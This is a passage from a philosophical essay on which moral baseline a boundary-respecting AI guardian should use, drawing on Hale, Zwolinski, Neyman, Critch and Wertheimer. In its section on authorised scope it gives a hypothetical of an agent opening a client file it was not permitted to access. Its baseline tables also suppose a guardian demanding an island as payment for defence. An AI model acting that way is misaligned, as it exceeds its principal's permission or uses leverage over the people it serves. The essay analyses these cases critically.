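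Hale's argument leads to conclusions that most of his admirers don't want. Zwolinski points out that the right to one's own body is also a right to exclude, and that the state enforces it even more firmly than property rights. By Hale's definition, a woman who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. Hale also held that moving rights from one group to another does not change the total amount of coercion. Zwolinski calls this "baseline nihilism", since it makes every system of rights equally coercive. Hale could accept this because he used "coercion" as a description, not a criticism. His argument is a good reason to deny that existing property is neutral, but it gives designers no reason to prefer another baseline.

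Zwolinski proposes to treat whether coercion exists as a matter of fact, and then judge its seriousness by three things: the importance of the options it closes, the alternatives that remain, and how directly it controls a person's body or will. A worker who must take a dangerous job or starve, in a town with one employer, does badly on all three, but would do much better with many possible employers and unemployment insurance. A guardian could rank its own interferences this way, and would learn that locking a gate is usually less serious than holding somebody down, but it would need to know which options matter most in a person's life.

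### The circularity objection

The same difficulty affects every baseline of this kind. Designers chose a boundary-only mandate to avoid giving a powerful AI a contested theory of what is good or just. But the mandate needs a baseline, and if that baseline is what people are owed, only a theory of justice can supply it. The mandate then seems to rest on the sort of theory it was meant to avoid.

Libertarians face an older form of the objection. Some define a voluntary exchange as one in which nobody violates anyone's rights, then defend a system of property by arguing that its exchanges are voluntary. Zwolinski notes that this defence assumes the property rights were legitimate to begin with. A guardian's designers would make the same mistake if they claimed that it protects existing property because it is neutral about who should own what.

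The best reply is that a short list of entitlements still assumes much less than a theory of welfare does. People who disagree about religion, taxes and the good life mostly agree that nobody may kill them, imprison them or take their organs. Even Barbara Fried, Hale's most sympathetic interpreter, wrote that bodily integrity evokes a strong and universally shared intuition about certain basic rights. With this list, a guardian can respect a man's refusal of cancer treatment without judging whether treatment would make him better off.

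The reply works as long as the list stays short and its items do not conflict. Suppose a guardian must release water that will either drown one person or flood a hundred empty houses. If the list protects bodies and not houses, the guardian floods the houses. If both choices flood only houses, as at the floodgate, the list does not settle the choice, and if both drown people, every choice takes something the list protects. Serena Olsaretti counts a threat as coercive if it would leave a person unacceptably badly off, and her account relies on an objective list of needs. A list like that could settle more cases, but it would also be a small theory of welfare.

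The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims that the mandate needs no theory of justice. It is less damaging to davidad, who already accepts clauses for food, water and air and only hopes that the whole list will be modest. The designers still have to persuade people to accept the list, and one way is to negotiate it.

### A treaty and its fallback

Neyman would leave the content of the mandate to a treaty. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, he suggests that the major powers first sign a compromise on the watchman's duties and then inspect its training closely enough to be sure nobody has added a secret loyalty. He is optimistic because the American states, for whom almost any compromise was better than no union, agreed on a constitution despite their quarrels over the slave trade and representation.

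The comparison also shows that an agreement can harm people who had no say in it. The states compromised by barring Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808, and the people enslaved through that trade had no part in the talks. An agreement is good evidence of what its signatories will accept, but it cannot show that they had the right to decide for everyone else.

A commenter on the post argued that war is the last resort in world politics today when talks fail, so if the watchman bans war, something else has to become the fallback. The commenter thought that on Earth this could reasonably be present property rights. Resources in space have no comparable fallback, because nobody owns them yet.

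The choice of fallback can determine the whole result. Suppose a strong country and a weak one are dividing 100 units of resources in space. In the simplest version of the standard solution, each side gets its fallback plus half of what is left.

| What happens if the talks fail | Strong country's fallback | Weak country's fallback | Agreed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | 10 | 75 and 25 |
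| No war, and whoever arrives first keeps what it finds | 80 | 10 | 85 and 15 |
| No war, and nobody may take anything | 0 | 0 | 50 and 50 |
| No war, and every person owns an equal share | 20 | 80 | 20 and 80 |

In the last row, the weak country has four fifths of the people. A ban on war does not always help the weak. In the second row, the weak country gets less than it would if it could still threaten to fight, because the ban protects the strong country's lead in rockets.

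The powers would also have to choose among these rows before the watchman exists, while war is still possible. The strong country expects 60 units from a war, so it has no reason to sign a treaty giving it 50 or 20. The commenter said more generally that powers may reject any watchman that leaves them worse off than they expect to be without one. The treaty can replace war as the fallback for later negotiations, but the threat of war still affects the treaty's terms.

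Neyman also considers having two watchmen, one American and one Chinese, if the powers cannot trust a single system. He notes that this would leave the powers' disagreements unresolved. If China invaded Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion, and the Chinese watchman might try to stop the American one from intervening. Each could claim to be preventing a violation, because the powers had never agreed where the boundary was.

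### Norms that distant agents might share

Critch hopes that agents could agree about boundaries without negotiating. In *acausal normalcy* (2023), he imagines civilisations so far apart that they can never communicate, each trying to work out which norms the others would accept. He conjectures that one such norm is respect for boundaries, which he takes to mean crossing a boundary only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, people should ask before entering somebody's home, and aliens should ask before visiting Earth. He thinks the idea would occur to almost any civilisation, because no being that can reason about norms could exist without boundaries of its own.

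Wei Dai asked why civilisations would adopt norms when each could work out its values and then merge them with everyone else's into a single utility function. Critch replied that merging is risky and that the parties would first have to agree on whether and how to merge. They might add their utilities or multiply their gains, and they would need protection against any party that had deliberately exaggerated its preferences.

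A small example supports him. Suppose option X gives two civilisations 9 and 1, and option Y gives them 4 and 4. Adding these values favours X, by 10 to 8, and multiplying them favours Y, by 16 to 9. But if the first civilisation could have had 3 without a deal, and the second nothing, multiplying their gains favours X, by 6 to 4. The parties do need to settle some things before they merge their values, including a baseline.

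Critch returned to the subject in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. Two friends who have agreed to meet in Paris, but can't contact each other to arrange where or when, will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch applies this to morality by asking what answer a huge and varied population of intelligent beings would most often give to a question such as "Is stealing good or bad?" if they were all trying to give the same answer. A behaviour is Schelling-good if the most common answer would be "good".

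For this purpose he defines stealing as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. He argues that the answer would be "bad", because every civilisation needs some of its resources to stay where it put them, and it is hard to imagine one that prospers while openly approving of theft. The argument is short enough for very different minds to find it and to expect others to find it too. The answer means only that stealing counts against an action, so other considerations may outweigh it.

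Critch observes that the argument doesn't depend on any particular system of property, since even people in a commune have expectations about who will use what. This makes wide agreement on the norm more plausible, but the norm gives a guardian only a reason not to upset settled expectations and no way to judge which ones are fair. Critch leaves stable predation and parasitism out of the definition of stealing because everyone already anticipates them. If everyone expects a slave's owner to take his earnings every week, the owner is not stealing from him by this definition. Slavery might violate other widely shared norms, but this one works like Nozick's baseline of normal expectation, which also fails in the slave case.

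The answer may also depend on how the question is worded. Critch thinks a civilisation that forbids theft among its own members but robs outsiders could still recognise "stealing is bad" as the common answer. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* replied that such a civilisation would find the question unnatural, because it combines stealing from members with stealing from outsiders. If asked about each separately, its members might expect everyone to agree that stealing from outsiders is good.

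Critch himself strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. Somebody would still have to build the norm into the guardian, along with a definition of which resources belong to whom.

### Boundaries that the law already protects

Existing law already defines some boundaries. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* noted that the limits of property and of a community's authority depend on culture and custom, and suggested that designers could match the boundaries the law now protects. Designers would then not have to derive everything from first principles, and governments would find the guardian easier to accept.

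Using existing law as the baseline seems the most practical proposal so far. The law of trespass, medical consent and pollution contains detailed answers, developed over centuries, to questions that Critch's measure of infiltration leaves open, and courts can deal with new cases. But laws differ between countries, and a guardian that polices invasions will work mostly where those laws conflict. Laws also provide remedies that only make sense after the fact, such as the payments to both groups of flooded owners in Houston.

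The designers must also decide which year's law to use. If the guardian enforces the law as it stood on the day of its deployment, it makes that law permanent. A guardian built in 1800 would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. If the guardian follows the law as it changes, whoever controls the legislature can remove a group's protection by passing a statute. A short list of entitlements that no statute can override would prevent the worst of these outcomes, as constitutional rights do, but the list would be a moralised baseline that the designers had chosen themselves.

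### Permission from someone with authority

Developers already use a simpler standard for AI agents. They ask whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions the person in charge allowed it to take and the files and systems they allowed it to use. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to check one client's invoices, and it opens another client's file. The agent has exceeded its scope even if it changed nothing and nobody is worse off. Checking this requires only a log of the agent's actions and a record of its permissions, so no one has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

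Authorised scope works here because the agent has a principal, a person or organisation with the authority to give it permission. The accountant is responsible for the invoices, can narrow or withdraw the permission, and must answer to her clients for mistakes. The scope also determines what the agent should do when it has no instruction, since anything the accountant has not allowed is forbidden. It does not deal with omissions. If the agent notices a fraud and says nothing, it has stayed within its scope, unless the accountant also told it to report what it finds.

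People can permit only what they have a right to permit, so a householder may let a guardian search his own home but not his neighbour's. Similarly, the people below the floodgate cannot authorise the guardian to flood the people above. If everyone affected had to agree, any one of them could veto either action. If a government decides for them, it needs authority to impose the loss, and that authority comes from a theory of what citizens owe one another.

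A guardian for the whole world has no obvious principal. The major powers could take that role, but people who live elsewhere have not given them that authority, and future generations cannot. For a mining probe on a distant planet, the designers could require the guardian to do nothing until somebody has the standing to permit it. The guardian would then leave the planet alone, but the rule would not settle whether it should stop a country that goes there without asking.

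Permission also has to be genuine. If a country lets the guardian's inspectors in because the guardian said it would otherwise stop defending the country, whether the permission counts depends on whether the proposal was a threat or an offer.

### Using several baselines at once

Since each baseline gives sensible answers in some cases, designers might try to combine them. They could cautiously forbid any action that is unacceptable under at least one baseline, or more leniently forbid only actions that are unacceptable under all of them.

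Suppose an invader is about to attack the country that the guardian has defended for ten years. The guardian can defend it, demand an island first, stand aside, or bomb the country's hospitals, which the invader would have left standing. The designers have three baselines:

- the null action, under which the guardian does nothing from now on;
- what everyone expects, which is that the guardian will defend the country free of charge;
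- a short list of what people are owed, which protects peaceful countries from attack but promises nobody a defender.

An action fails if it leaves someone worse off than the baseline does.

| What the guardian does | Null action | What everyone expects | What people are owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the country by destroying the invader's weapons | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Does the same, in return for an island | Fails | Fails | Passes |
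| Stands aside | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Bombs the hospitals | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the baseline is the null action, the defence counts as harming the invader, who would otherwise have kept his weapons. The cautious rule therefore forbids all four options, even though one of them must happen. The lenient rule forbids only the bombing, so it lets the guardian abandon a country that trusted it or demand an island from a country that can't refuse.

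Adding baselines makes both problems worse. If each baseline independently ruled out 30% of actions, the cautious rule would forbid about 66% with three baselines and 83% with five, while the lenient rule would forbid 2.7% and then 0.2%. Real baselines overlap more than independent ones would, particularly on poisonings and unprovoked bombings, so the actual figures would be less extreme. But adding a baseline can never make the cautious rule permit more or the lenient rule forbid more.

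Nozick's rule for the slave becomes the cautious rule when applied to many people. If each person may choose the baseline he prefers, an action wrongs him whenever at least one baseline would have left him better off. The invader will choose the null action as his baseline, and the country will choose the free defence it expected.

A majority vote would avoid both extremes, and here it would select the defence or standing aside, since each fails under only one baseline. Adding another "doing nothing" baseline, such as switching off the guardian's power, could change the result because the two versions would often give the same result.

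According to *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several baselines were useful, and that the right one depends on what is at issue in a particular claim. A court can work this way because it knows whether it is deciding a punishment or the validity of a contract. A guardian could likewise use one baseline to decide whether a patient's consent is valid and another to decide whom to compensate for a flood, but its designers would have to specify in advance which baseline to use for which question.

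They could also rank the baselines and apply the second only to actions that the first allows. A natural first baseline is what people are owed, which rules out the bombing. The guardian must then defend the country without charge if the second baseline is what everyone expects, or stand aside if it is the null action.
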